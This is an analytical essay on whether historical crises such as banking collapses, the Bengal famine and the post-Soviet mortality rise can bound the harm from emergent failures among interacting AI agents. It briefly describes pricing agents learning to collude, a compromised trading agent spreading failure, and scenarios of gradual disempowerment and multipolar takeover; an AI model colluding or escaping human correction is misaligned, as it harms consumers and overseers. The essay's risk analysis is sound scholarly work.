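# Whether historical systemic crises can bound the harm from emergent AI agent failures

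## The argument that past crises set an upper bound on harm

A systemic crisis is a failure that spreads through a whole system, such as banking or the power grid. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that the concept gained prominence after the Great Depression, began to shape financial regulation in the 1990s and became more established in European Union rules after the 2008 crisis. Researchers have since applied it to artificial intelligence. They are concerned about emergent agent failures, in which interactions among many AI agents cause large-scale harm that no single agent or person planned.

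The record of AI agents is too short to show how much harm an emergent failure could do. The nearest precedents are financial crashes, blackouts and famines, which can also arise without anyone intending them. The upper-bound argument is that an emergent agent failure could do no more harm than the worst past systemic crises.

### Agents, populations and harm without a culprit

An AI agent is software that takes in information about its surroundings, then chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal without a person directing each step. The term is used loosely. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) count everything from a program that controls a heating system to one that drives a car. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for more autonomous and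 goal-directed systems. Most agents in the recent literature run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, and they trade, book travel or write code for a person or a firm.

A population of interacting agents consists of many such programs, usually working for different people, each responding to what the others do. The population can behave in ways that nobody could deduce by studying its members one at a time, which Darius and colleagues call emergent behaviour. As a result, according to the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

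A small case from 2011 shows the mechanism. A researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, and found used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen tracked the two new listings daily and described what happened in a post that the AI Incident Database preserves as *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to undercut it slightly. A few hours later, the rival's program set its own price at 1.270589 times the new figure. Eisen guessed that this second seller did not own the book and meant to buy the other copy if an order came in. Each rule made sense alone, but together they multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, every day, which doubles a price in roughly three days. The higher price peaked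 at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Somebody then noticed, and the next day the cheaper copy cost $106.23. Apart from lacking a check for absurd prices, neither program had a fault that testing it alone would have revealed, and neither seller wanted a price that no customer would pay.

If the product of the two factors had been below 1, the prices would have drifted down instead. A similar threshold applies to cascades, in which one failure causes others, as when a bank defaults and its creditors then default too. The branching factor, *R*, is the average number of further failures that one failure causes. If *R* is below 1, the cascade dies out, and a single initial failure leads on average to 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*) failures in total. That is 2 failures if *R* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9, and 100 if it is 0.99. If *R* is above 1, a cascade can grow until nothing is left to fail or somebody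 stops it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of language-model trading agents, uses a model of this kind to examine when one compromised agent can start an outbreak.

Harm can also affect many agents without spreading from one to another. This can happen in a monoculture, a population in which most agents run on the same model or software and so share its faults. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of a government that standardises on one agent model. This exposes every office to any flaw in that model, though the choice looks prudent because officials have only one model to test and control.

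### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents into three modes, based on whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination occurs when agents that share an objective fail to act together towards it. To demonstrate this, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

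In a conflict, the agents' objectives overlap but differ, and they end up with an outcome that could be made better for someone without making anyone worse off. This broad definition covers wars, lawsuits and the exhaustion of a shared fishery. One of the report's milder examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing programs in 2017, and economists found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Such programs can learn to collude without instructions to do so.

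The three modes differ in how well past evidence covers them. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at modelling one another. They argue that conflict and collusion could get worse with capability, because both arise from a tension between what the agents pursue and what people want. A history of weak systems may therefore be a poor guide to the harm that strong ones do through conflict or collusion. The taxonomy does not address the size of the harm. Hammond and colleagues chose examples "at a more modest scale" than the extinction scenarios of some other writers, but they put no limit on what a multi-agent failure could do.

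### The argument in premises

No author appears to have published the upper-bound argument in full. The version below combines claims that different writers hold, some of whom would reject the conclusion.

1. Emergent agent failures resemble past systemic crises, because neither has a planner.
2. Past systemic crises were costly, but societies survived them.
3. Nothing about AI agents makes an emergent agent failure worse than those crises.
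4. Therefore the worst past systemic crisis bounds the harm that an emergent agent failure could do.

The resemblance in premise 1 has the widest support. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the systemic risks of AI to the crisis of 2008, which grew out of many individually reasonable choices rather than any single bank's decision. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* gives a similar account of the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in some fifteen minutes. It describes how participants that reacted correctly to their inputs amplified a shock that none of them had caused alone.

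The closest statement to premise 2, that societies survive, comes from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026). The paper points out that financial collapse, communications failure or regional war does not automatically imply extinction, because people live far apart, in differing circumstances, and can adapt. "Survivable" here describes humanity or a society as a whole, so a famine that kills millions of people counts as survivable. The paper's claim is also weaker than the argument needs, because it leaves open how much harm short of extinction a collapse can do. Nor does the paper support premise 3, since it warns that institutions which depend on shared models may fail together.

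The work of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor comes closest to supporting premise 3. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as continuous with earlier technologies and recommends resilience as the main answer to catastrophic risks. In slides of the same title, Narayanan concludes that there is work to do on preparedness for such risks "but we're on track". However, the essay describes what they consider the median outcome, and they say that they have not tried to quantify probabilities. Someone can accept all of this and still think that the worst case is far worse than any precedent.

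### A ceiling, a probability or a rough guide

Much of the disagreement depends on what "bounds" means in the conclusion. Let *M* be the harm done by the worst past systemic crisis and *H* the harm done by a future emergent agent failure, both in the same unit, such as deaths or lost output.

As a hard ceiling, the conclusion means that *H* cannot exceed *M*. This does not follow from the premises, even if all three are true in their natural sense. If agent failures come from exactly the same process as past crises, *M* is still only the largest event that process has produced so far. Someone making the same argument just before the worst crisis on record would have set the ceiling at the previous worst crisis, and would have been wrong within a few years. To make the argument valid, a defender has to add that the record already contains the worst possible event, which is most of what the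 argument was supposed to establish.

A probabilistic bound is the weaker claim that, over a stated period such as the next thirty years, the chance that *H* exceeds *M* is at most some small number *p*. A single imaginable exception does not refute this claim, but its defender has to estimate *p* from past events. That requires enough events to estimate how quickly crises become rarer as they grow larger. It also requires stationarity, the assumption that the process producing events stays the same over time. On this reading, premise 3 is the stationarity assumption that adding AI agents to the economy does not change the odds.

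The weakest reading of the argument treats past crises as a rough guide to the typical size of harm. An ordinary emergent agent failure would then do about as much harm as an ordinary crash or blackout. Narayanan and Kapoor's median outcome is consistent with this reading, which might be enough for a planner deciding how many backup generators to buy. But the typical size of harm does not limit the worst case, so this reading does not give an upper bound.

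### Which premise each objection denies

The survivorship objection challenges premise 2. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a risk only from the cases that survived to be observed. A catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it, so the recorded crises would look survivable whether the underlying danger was small or large. The objection is weaker for smaller crises. A crisis that kills one person in a hundred leaves many witnesses, so the record should include a representative share of such crises.

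Premise 1 faces the problem of choosing a reference class, the set of past events that a forecaster treats as comparable to the one in question. The absence of a planner is a weak basis for comparing agent failures with past crises, since traffic jams have no planner either. Darius and colleagues suspect that the collapse of an entire financial system has a structure of interactions that probably occurs in no other domain. Hacker and colleagues accept finance as a precedent but stress that markets work within fairly well-defined limits of capital and regulation, whereas AI ecosystems are more opaque and more prone to feedback loops. A defender can reply that every forecast needs some reference class and that a difference in structure may make agent failures milder. The reply is fair, but it supports using past crises as a rough guide much more than it supports using them as an upper bound.

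The speed and similarity of AI agents are reasons to doubt premise 3, that agents make nothing worse. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) expect AI either to increase systemic financial risk or to stabilise the system, depending among other things on the objectives people give it. But in *AI financial crises*, published on VoxEU, they argue that stress which once took days or weeks to unfold can now happen in minutes or hours, and that future crises will probably be more intense than any so far. This directly contradicts the claim that past crises set an upper bound on harm, though it rests on an argument about mechanisms, since nobody has yet observed such a crisis.

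Similarity among agents is a separate risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) observes that financial stability depends on trouble striking firms mostly one at a time, so that some firms' gains offset others' losses. Firms lose that protection when their agents all run on one model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports a simulation in which 400 agents, using a model that sells when prices fall, deepened a crash the size of 2010's from 9.2% to 17.3% without any attacker. That result depends on every agent having the same tendency to sell, and Hammond and colleagues list a mixture of models among the remedies. Whether real markets will have that mixture is an open question, but it is less likely because few firms can afford to build leading models.

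Another objection to premise 3, which also undermines premise 2, concerns the loss of human correction. Past crises ended partly because people hesitated, renegotiated and changed the rules, and because institutions were slow enough to give them time. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, would remove these frictions and with them the margin of error that let flawed institutions persist. If so, past societies survived with the help of a safeguard that may no longer exist. The claim is about a hypothetical technology, and the evidence from existing cases is mixed. A person ended the price spiral on Amazon, but only after it had run for well over a week. In the Flash Crash, a temporary halt to trading gave people time to respond, and regulators can extend the rule behind it to other systems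 where agents act faster than their overseers.

The objection from new scale is the broadest denial of premise 3. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) describes a scenario in which millions or billions of agents, each doing exactly what its owner intended, together produce something like a flash crash that reaches well beyond finance. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes an accumulative hypothesis on which surviving past crises does not show that we will survive future ones. Under this hypothesis, local disruptions gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and social trust, until a modest shock sets off cascades that could end in irreversible collapse. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch describes scenarios of human extinction that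 no single agency causes.

An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, gives another reason for doubt, calling multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. If so, the harm could be as large as that of whatever the agents catalyse, such as a cyberattack, and past accidents would be the wrong comparison.

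Sienicki and Sienicki give the best answer to the extreme claims of harm. They argue that a path from disruption to permanent catastrophe requires wide propagation, failed intervention and failed recovery, and that each step needs its own evidence. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis describes such a path but does not show that each step is likely. A defender of the upper bound would likewise have to identify the mechanism that stops a cascade before it exceeds the worst crisis on record.

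## How much output past crises cost, and what output leaves out

The size of the worst crisis on record depends on the unit used to measure it. Economists have measured past crises most thoroughly in output, the goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Their figures, which cover hundreds of crises over more than a century, are the best evidence for the upper-bound argument. In more than half of the banking crises covered, the country lost less than a third of one year's output.

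### How economists compute output loss

The standard record of banking crises, Laeven and Valencia's *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (2026), lists 164 crises between 1970 and 2025, including some borderline cases. They count an episode as a crisis when a country's banks show serious distress, such as runs or heavy losses, and the government intervenes on a large scale in response.

For each crisis, they fit a smooth trend to the country's inflation-adjusted output over the preceding twenty years, or as few as four where the data are shorter. They then extend the trend forward at its own growth rate. The output loss is the sum of trend minus actual output over the first year of the crisis and the next three, divided by one year's trend output.

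Suppose that a country's trend output is 100 in the first year of a crisis, then 102, 104 and 106, while its actual output is 98, then 94, 95 and 97. The gaps of 2, 8, 9 and 9 add up to an output loss of 28% of a year's output, close to the 30.0% that Laeven and Valencia give for the American crisis that began in 2007. The economy itself shrank much less. If the country produced 98 in the year before the crisis, its output fell only to 94, or about 4%, and the rest of the loss is growth that never happened.

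Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, instead measure the fall in output per person from each peak to the following trough, and keep only falls of at least 10%. The imaginary country above would not appear in their record. They find 152 such falls in 36 countries up to 2006, and 95 comparable falls in consumer spending in the 24 countries with good enough data. The table shows both records, but its first row uses a different measure from the others, so a 30% loss in that row is a much milder event than a 30% fall further down.

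| Record | Measure | Events | Typical size | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laeven and Valencia, banking crises, 1970–2025 | Four years' output below trend, as a share of one year's trend output | 164 | Median 31.75% in high-income countries, 10.8% in others | 0 to 143.4% (Kuwait, 1982) |
| Barro and Ursúa, all falls of 10% or more, 1870–2006 | Peak-to-trough fall in output per person | 152 | Mean 20.7% | 10% to 74% (Germany, Second World War) |
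| First World War | Same | 27 | Mean 21% | 10% to 48% (Belgium) |
| Great Depression | Same | 22 | Mean 22% | 10% to 41% (Singapore) |
| Second World War | Same | 25 | Mean 36% | 10% to 74% (Germany) |
| After the Second World War | Same | 30 | Mean 17% | 10% to 34% (Singapore) |

The rows for single periods draw on a slightly larger set of 39 countries, some of which have gaps in their data.

Around forty of the banking crises show no loss, and ten show a loss of more than a year's output, including Lebanon's from 2019 (133.5%) and Ireland's from 2008 (107.7%). Laeven and Valencia warn that the banks did not necessarily cause all of the losses that occurred around the crises. The four years counted for Lebanon include the COVID-19 pandemic. A crisis can also show no loss even though output fell. Ukraine's output had been falling for years before its 1998 crisis, so a trend fitted to those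 years would point downwards, and a further fall could match it. Changing how the trend is calculated changes the size of the losses, but Laeven and Valencia found earlier that it leaves the ranking of crises much the same.

### The case for a bound

The longer record is more useful to a defender of the bound because it has enough large events to count. Fourteen of the 152 falls in output reached 40%. Twelve of those came in the Second World War, one in the First, and the other in Greece before 1914. People plan wars, so a defender can fairly put them in a different reference class from emergent failures. Among the falls in output that Barro and Ursúa matched with falls in consumer spending, the average was 27.2% in the 31 cases where the country was fighting a war and 12.9% in the 81 where it was not.

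These counts allow a rough probabilistic bound. Fourteen falls of 40% or more in about 4,650 country-years imply that a given country has roughly a 0.3% chance of beginning one each year, and only one such fall in the record happened outside the world wars. All 152 falls ended, and Barro and Ursúa estimate that a country in such a slump has a 28% chance of leaving it each year.

However, thirteen of the fourteen worst falls came from two wars that struck many countries at once, so as evidence about a worldwide disaster they are closer to two independent observations than to thirteen. Barro and Ursúa also point out that data tend to be missing for the worst crises. Their 39 countries do not include Russia or China, which both suffered enormous famines in the twentieth century.

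### Deaths barely register

Economists price deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they infer from how much people pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, or accept to slightly increase it. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use values of about that size.

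At the standard value of $10 million per life, a million deaths cost $10 trillion, or about 33% of the roughly $30 trillion the United States produces in a year. The country has some 340 million people, so output per person is about $88,000. If a million people who produced the average amount died, output would fall by about $88 billion a year, or 0.3%. Over the four years that Laeven and Valencia count, the loss would total about 1.2% of a year's output. Barro and Ursúa measure output per person, which would not change in this case and would rise if the dead were mostly retired.

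The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 is an example of this mismatch. It killed 3 to 5% of the developed world's population, according to *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*. Marketplace (2009) quoted a later version of Barro's count, in which the pandemic accounted for 13 of 158 slumps and seemed to be the fourth-worst economic event since 1870, still behind the Great Depression. *Life and death during the Great Depression* (Tapia Granados and Diez Roux, 2009) found that life expectancy in the United States rose during the Depression while output per person fell by 29%. But *Race and life expectancy in the United States in the Great Depression* (Bruckner, Ima and colleagues, 2018) found that the rise for the whole population was in line with the trend since 1900.

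Losing a given share of people does more harm than losing the same share of consumption, because people who die lose everything that makes life worth living rather than part of it. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2021) notes that most economic work on catastrophes nevertheless assumes lost consumption rather than mass death. Martin and Pindyck show how to convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption, and estimate that it would be worth giving up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. *Which catastrophes should be averted?*, a Mapping Ignorance article about their research, gives the example of a pandemic that kills 3.5% of people, which would reduce welfare as much as a drop of roughly 17.5% in consumption.

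If the ratio of five points of consumption for each point of mortality holds for the influenza of 1918, its deaths alone were equivalent to a 15 to 25% fall in consumption. Consumption fell by an average of 21% in the countries that the Great Depression hit hard. The pandemic's deaths were therefore about as bad as the Depression's fall in consumption, not counting the output that the pandemic also destroyed.

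### Permanent losses

In the imaginary country, output is still 9 below trend when the count stops after four years. The 28% figure is a fair estimate of the loss if the economy catches up the next year, but the loss is many times larger if it never catches up.

To add up losses that never end, economists discount them, which means giving less weight to a loss the further off it is. At a discount rate of 2%, a loss *t* years from now counts for 1/1.02ᵗ of the same loss today. Losing 1% of output every year for ever then costs

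1% × (1/1.02 + 1/1.02² + 1/1.02³ + …) = 1% / 0.02 = 50%

of a year's output. Losing 10% of output for three years costs 30%, or slightly less with discounting. The small permanent loss is the worse of the two, but a four-year count would put it at 4% and the temporary one at 30%.

This result depends on the discount rate. If both losses are discounted at more than about 3.6% a year, the temporary loss costs more. The calculation also assumes that the economy does not grow. If output grows by 1% a year, the permanent loss grows with it and costs 1% / (0.02 − 0.01), or a full year's output.

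There is good evidence that crises do lasting damage to output. Cecchetti, Kohler and Upper (2009) found that many systemic banking crises lowered output for a long time, and that even countries that grew faster afterwards took years to make up the loss. They add that standard estimates of the cost of crises omit permanent effects. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* estimates that countries later recover roughly half of the consumption they lose in a disaster. The average disaster in Barro and Ursúa's record cut consumption by 22%, so about 11% would be lost permanently. At a 2% discount rate, that permanent loss is equivalent to losing 5.5 years of consumption.

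Counting permanent losses makes past crises look worse, which helps the defender of the bound because a higher record is harder to beat. But it also makes it easier for a future failure to match the published figures. At a 2% discount rate, a permanent loss of just under 3% of output is equivalent to the 143.4% loss that Laeven and Valencia give for Kuwait, the largest in their database. An agent failure that made every market work slightly worse permanently could cause a loss that large without ever looking like a crash. Any comparison with past crises has to use the same time horizon for both.

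### Harms outside the measure

Output hardly reflects deaths or the loss of political control, both of which are relevant to an AI catastrophe. People can lose control of their government in a coup, or slowly, in what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, while the economy keeps growing. Barro and Ursúa's data show a 40% fall in consumption and a 24% fall in output in the period of Chile's military takeover in the 1970s, but those figures measure only the slump. If the economy had boomed under the generals, the takeover would not appear in the data.

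Output can also rise while people consume less. In 1943, British consumer spending per person was 17% below its pre-war peak, while output per person was slightly above its pre-war peak because the government was buying weapons. The war effort had wide public support, but the figures would look the same in an economy whose agents produced more and more for purposes nobody had chosen. Averages also hide how losses are distributed, as Barro and Ursúa acknowledge, so a failure that ruined one person in fifty might not show up in national data.

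Irreversible change is the hardest of these harms to express in output. Discounting can handle a permanent fall in production, but it treats the fall as a loss that a large enough gain elsewhere could cancel. If everyone died and output stopped for ever, the loss at a 2% discount rate would be 100% / 0.02, or fifty years of output. That is about nine times the 5.5 years for an average disaster in the historical record, and few people would accept that human extinction is only nine times as bad.

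### The reply from comparability

A reasonable defense of output is that statisticians compile it in broadly the same way everywhere, so an economist can compare Ireland's crisis of 2008 with Thailand's of 1997. That would be much harder with a measure of suffering or political freedom. Laeven and Valencia likewise consider their figures suitable mainly for showing the relative size of losses across crises.

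Output is also correlated with other things people value. People in richer countries generally live longer and get more schooling. The correlation holds in many disasters too. The wars behind thirteen of the fourteen worst falls in output also killed tens of millions of people. It is hard to imagine a sudden catastrophe threatening a whole society's survival without reducing its output.

This is a good defence of output as a way to rank ordinary crises. An upper bound must also hold in exceptional cases where output doesn't track other harms, such as a pandemic that kills mostly the old, or a society that grows richer as its people lose control of it. Converting every harm into output, as Martin and Pindyck do with deaths, would be hard to do reliably. The value of a statistical life comes from choices about tiny individual risks, so it may be a poor guide to the deaths of a tenth of a population,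 and nobody has a comparable estimate for the loss of self-government. It would be safer to state one bound in output and another in deaths. The bound on deaths would have to rest mainly on famines, since few banking crises have killed people in large numbers.

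## Famines and the post-Soviet rise in deaths

A bound on deaths has to start with famines. Most estimates put the toll of the 1943 Bengal famine at two to three million people. The rise in deaths across the former Soviet Union in the 1990s was about as large, although no famine or major war explains it. Nobody planned either disaster, but government decisions contributed to both, and researchers still disagree about how much.

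### How Bengal's labourers lost their claim on food

Bengal was a province of British India that covered what is now Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. In October 1942 a cyclone hit the province, and a fungal disease then damaged the winter rice crop, which normally supplied almost three-quarters of the year's rice. Japan had conquered Burma earlier that year, which cut off imports. The official Famine Inquiry Commission concluded that a serious rice shortage was the main cause of the famine.

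In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen used the Commission's own figures to dispute this. Supply in 1943 was about 5% below the average of the previous five years, but 13% above its level in 1941, when there was no famine. After he added imported wheat and adjusted for population growth, food per person was about 9% higher in 1943 than in 1941.

Sen's explanation is based on entitlement, the food that a person can obtain with what they own or can sell. A farm labourer has only work to sell. If the labourer can find *q* days of work at a daily wage of *w*, and rice costs *p* per pound, the most rice the labourer can get is

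*F* = *q* × *w* / *p*.

*F* falls if there is less work, if the wage drops, or if the price of rice rises faster than the wage. Any of these can happen while the total amount of food stays the same.

To measure the fall, Sen took wages from the log books of a farm and a dairy near Bolpur, in western Bengal, and compared them with local retail prices. The table sets each series at 100 in December 1941.

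| Month | Price of rice | Daily wage | Rice that a day's wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| September 1942 | 114 | 100 | 88 |
| November 1942 | 221 | 84 | 38 |
| February 1943 | 179 | 135 | 75 |
| May 1943 | 557 | 135 | 24 |
| August 1943 | 536 | 168 | 31 |
| December 1943 | 236 | 186 | 79 |

In December 1941, a day's wage bought about five pounds of rice. In May 1943 it bought about 1.3 pounds, roughly what one adult needs for a day, leaving nothing for a family.

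Sen attributes the first rise in prices, during 1942, to demand. The government was paying for military construction largely by printing money, so people with war work had more to spend on rice. Most farm labourers did not benefit from this boom. Prices had been stable for decades, and employers were slow to raise cash wages.

From March 1943, people's reactions to the first price rise pushed prices up further. Rice had more than doubled in price within a year, while borrowing in Calcutta cost about 7%, so farmers and traders could expect a large profit from holding on to rice. Sen argues that this hoarding turned a moderate shortfall in the crop into an exceptional shortfall in the market. The sight of hungry people convinced others that prices would keep rising, which gave them a reason to hoard too. Meanwhile, struggling families stopped buying fish, milk and haircuts, which ruined the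 people who sold them. By the summer, a haircut bought less than a fifth as much rice as it had in December 1941.

This part of Sen's account most resembles an emergent failure. As with the two booksellers on Amazon, each person's response made sense on its own, but together they pushed the price beyond what people could pay.

The pattern of destitution supports him. A survey of 386 villages found that between January 1943 and May 1944, 9.6% of fishing families and 4.6% of farm labourers' families became destitute, compared with 1.3% of peasant and sharecropper families, who received rice directly from the harvest. Calcutta's regular residents mostly escaped starvation because the government and employers supplied them with subsidised food.

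### Counting the dead

The Commission estimated one million excess deaths in 1943, added about 420,000 that officials had registered in the first half of 1944, and gave the total as about 1.5 million. Sen extended the count to 1946 because malaria, cholera and smallpox went on killing people long after the worst of the hunger. For his higher estimate, he started with 673,000 excess registered deaths in West Bengal, added 51% for unregistered deaths, and multiplied by three because West Bengal had about a third of the province's population. The result was 3.05 million deaths, well over half of them after 1943.

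Sen admits that multiplying by three is bold, and other methods give different totals. *Making Famine History* (Ó Gráda 2007) reports estimates from 0.8 to 3.8 million deaths and puts the scholarly consensus at about 2.1 million, or roughly 3% of the population.

Nobody in authority had good figures on deaths during the Bengal famine of 1943. At its height, the British minister responsible for India put the toll at about a thousand deaths a week, when the true figure was about forty thousand. Rice output was also a poor guide to the death toll, since Bengal harvested the largest rice crop in its history in December 1943, the month the death rate peaked.

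### Shortage, speculation and wartime decisions

Peter Bowbrick, an economist and long-standing critic of Sen, thinks the shortage was real. In *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, he points out that the cost of living rose at much the same rate in Bengal as elsewhere in India until the cyclone and the halt in trade between provinces. It rose rapidly only after that, in line with the price of rice. On this view, scarcity caused the inflation. Bowbrick also objects that Sen does not explain why inflation on this scale would hit only Bengal, or why it would stop after a harvest.

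The disagreement has practical consequences. In *The Bengal Famine*, Bowbrick says the provincial government decided that the shortage was mainly psychological and released grain in Calcutta to frighten speculators into selling. If the speculators had little to sell, the release used up scarce grain in the best-fed part of the province.

Ó Gráda (2010), in *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency*, examines the results of official searches for hoards. Over two days in August 1943, 2,850 officers inspected homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah and found almost nothing they could classify as a hoard. An earlier search of the countryside had turned up more than 300,000 tons, but the provincial government judged that the owners needed nearly all of it. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 concerned rice. Ó Gráda adds that if merchants had been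 holding large stocks, prices should have fallen further after the next harvest as those stocks were released.

This is strong evidence against large-scale speculation, but it does not settle the size of the shortage. Crop statistics were poor, and nobody had data on the rice left over from earlier years. Ó Gráda concludes that there was a shortfall but nobody can measure it accurately. His figures also support part of Sen's case, that who could buy food mattered a great deal even if there was too little of it. The harvest fell most in western Bengal, while nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths between mid-1943 and mid-1944 occurred in the east. When he compared 24 districts, the fall in farm output explained little of the difference in deaths. Eastern districts normally depended on rice from elsewhere, so they suffered most when trade broke down.

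Ó Gráda's main conclusion is that the famine was "the product of wartime priorities". To hinder a Japanese invasion, the authorities requisitioned and destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people. This deprived fishermen and boatmen of their living and made it harder to move rice. Other provinces restricted grain exports to protect their own consumers. In June 1943, rice cost nearly five times as much in one Bengali market as in one in Sind, in western India. A national plan had promised Bengal 370,000 tons of rice for the year from December 1942, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months. In *Reassessing the Bengal Famine of 1943*, Jungkow and Anderson (2024) consider this break-up of the Indian economy one of three aspects of the famine that earlier writers neglected.

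By mid-July the viceroy, Britain's chief representative in India, was asking London for food imports as a matter of extreme urgency. The war cabinet offered a token shipment of wheat and some Iraqi barley. In September it decided not to divert ships to carry grain to India before the next harvest. Sen says his theory does not excuse this decision, because ending a famine takes a large public stock of food whatever caused it.

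The Bengal famine was therefore emergent at the start and much less so by the end. Before the summer of 1943, the harm grew out of reactions by traders, employers and provincial governments, none of whom intended a famine. For example, each province had its own reason for restricting exports, but together the restrictions cut off trade that might have relieved Bengal. After July, a small group of ministers knew that people were starving and chose to use the ships for something else. The deaths are hard to divide between the two stages, but most occurred after the ministers had been warned.

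The Irish famine of the 1840s began with a plant disease that ruined the potato crop in both 1845 and 1846. About a million people, or 12% of the population, died between 1846 and 1852. Ó Gráda finds that food markets in Ireland adjusted to shortages about as quickly as in normal times, but this was too slow because the telegraph and bulk steam shipping had yet to speed up the world grain trade. The government was also to blame for relief schemes that failed many people. Public works paid too little to live on, partly because officials feared distorting the labour market, and badly run workhouses spread disease. Soup kitchens worked better, feeding more than a third of the population at their peak in 1847, which suggests that the authorities could have saved many more lives.

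### Deaths after the end of the Soviet Union

Deaths in Russia rose in the early 1990s without a failed harvest. Life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 64 years in 1990 to between 57 and 58 in 1994. It recovered to about 61 by 1998, then fell below 59 again in the early 2000s. Life expectancy for women fell by about three years between 1990 and 1994. It also fell steeply in the Baltic states, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, but soon began to rise in Poland and the Czech Republic.

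Estimates of the total depend on the baseline. UNICEF put the number of excess deaths across the former communist countries in the 1990s at about 3.2 million. Men, Brennan and colleagues (2003) estimated that 2.5 to 3 million more Russian adults died in middle age between 1992 and 2001 than would have died at 1991 rates. The United Nations Development Programme counted nearly ten million "missing men" by comparing the ratio of men to women with a normal one, so its figure also reflects men lost before 1991.

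David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee (2009) blamed the speed of economic reform. In *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, they compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across the former communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They defined mass privatisation as transferring at least a quarter of large state firms to private owners within two years, through vouchers or giveaways to managers and workers. In countries that did this, male mortality rose 12.8% in the short term (95% confidence interval 7.9% to 17.7%). Male unemployment also rose sharply, which suggests how the policy might have killed people, since Soviet firms had often provided health care and housing as well as wages. The association was weaker where more people belonged to a church, trade union or other organisation.

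John Earle and Scott Gehlbach (2010) re-analysed the same data in *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* The association disappeared when they recalculated the measure of privatisation, allowed a short delay before a policy could affect deaths, or gave each country its own underlying mortality trend. They also compared regions within Russia and found no sign that privatisation had raised deaths. Christopher Gerry, Tomasz Mickiewicz and Zlatko Nikoloski published a re-analysis under the same title and also found that the result was not robust.

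The adjustment for trends is debatable, because if a policy raises deaths gradually over several years, a separate trend for each country will absorb some of the policy's real effect. The other two changes are harder to dismiss, because a sound finding should still hold with a sensible delay and a corrected list of dates.

Azarova and colleagues (2017), including Stuckler, King and McKee, then used a better design. *The Effect of Rapid Privatisation on Mortality in Mono-industrial Towns in Post-Soviet Russia* compares 20 towns that each depended on one industry, some of which had privatised quickly and others slowly. The researchers interviewed almost 14,000 residents about their relatives' lives and deaths. After adjusting for smoking, drinking, deprivation and other differences, they found that working-age men in the fast-privatising towns had 13% higher mortality (confidence interval 1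 to 26%).

Comparing similar towns removes many of the differences between countries that weakened the earlier study. However, the lower end of the interval is close to no effect, and the towns that privatised quickly may have differed in ways that the interviews missed. Taken at face value, 13% is much less than the rise of about 40% in Russian deaths between 1990 and 1994, although comparing towns cannot measure any effect that privatisation had on both groups.

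Mikhail Gorbachev's government campaigned against alcohol between 1985 and 1988 by cutting production, raising prices and restricting sales. Deaths fell, then surged after the campaign ended. In *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (2013), Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller used archives to assemble data for Russian provinces from 1978 to 2000. They found that the end of the campaign explains a large share of the post-Soviet rise in deaths. The rise was concentrated in alcohol-related causes and among working-age men, who drank most. Some of these men would have died in the 1980s without the campaign, so part of the surge consisted of postponed deaths.

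This account fits the geography well, since the campaign covered the whole Soviet Union but not Poland. It is less convincing for the second rise in deaths, which followed Russia's financial crisis of 1998, a decade after the campaign ended. The explanations are compatible, because men who lost their jobs could drink more when vodka was cheap. The evidence is stronger for alcohol than for mass privatisation, but neither explains the whole crisis.

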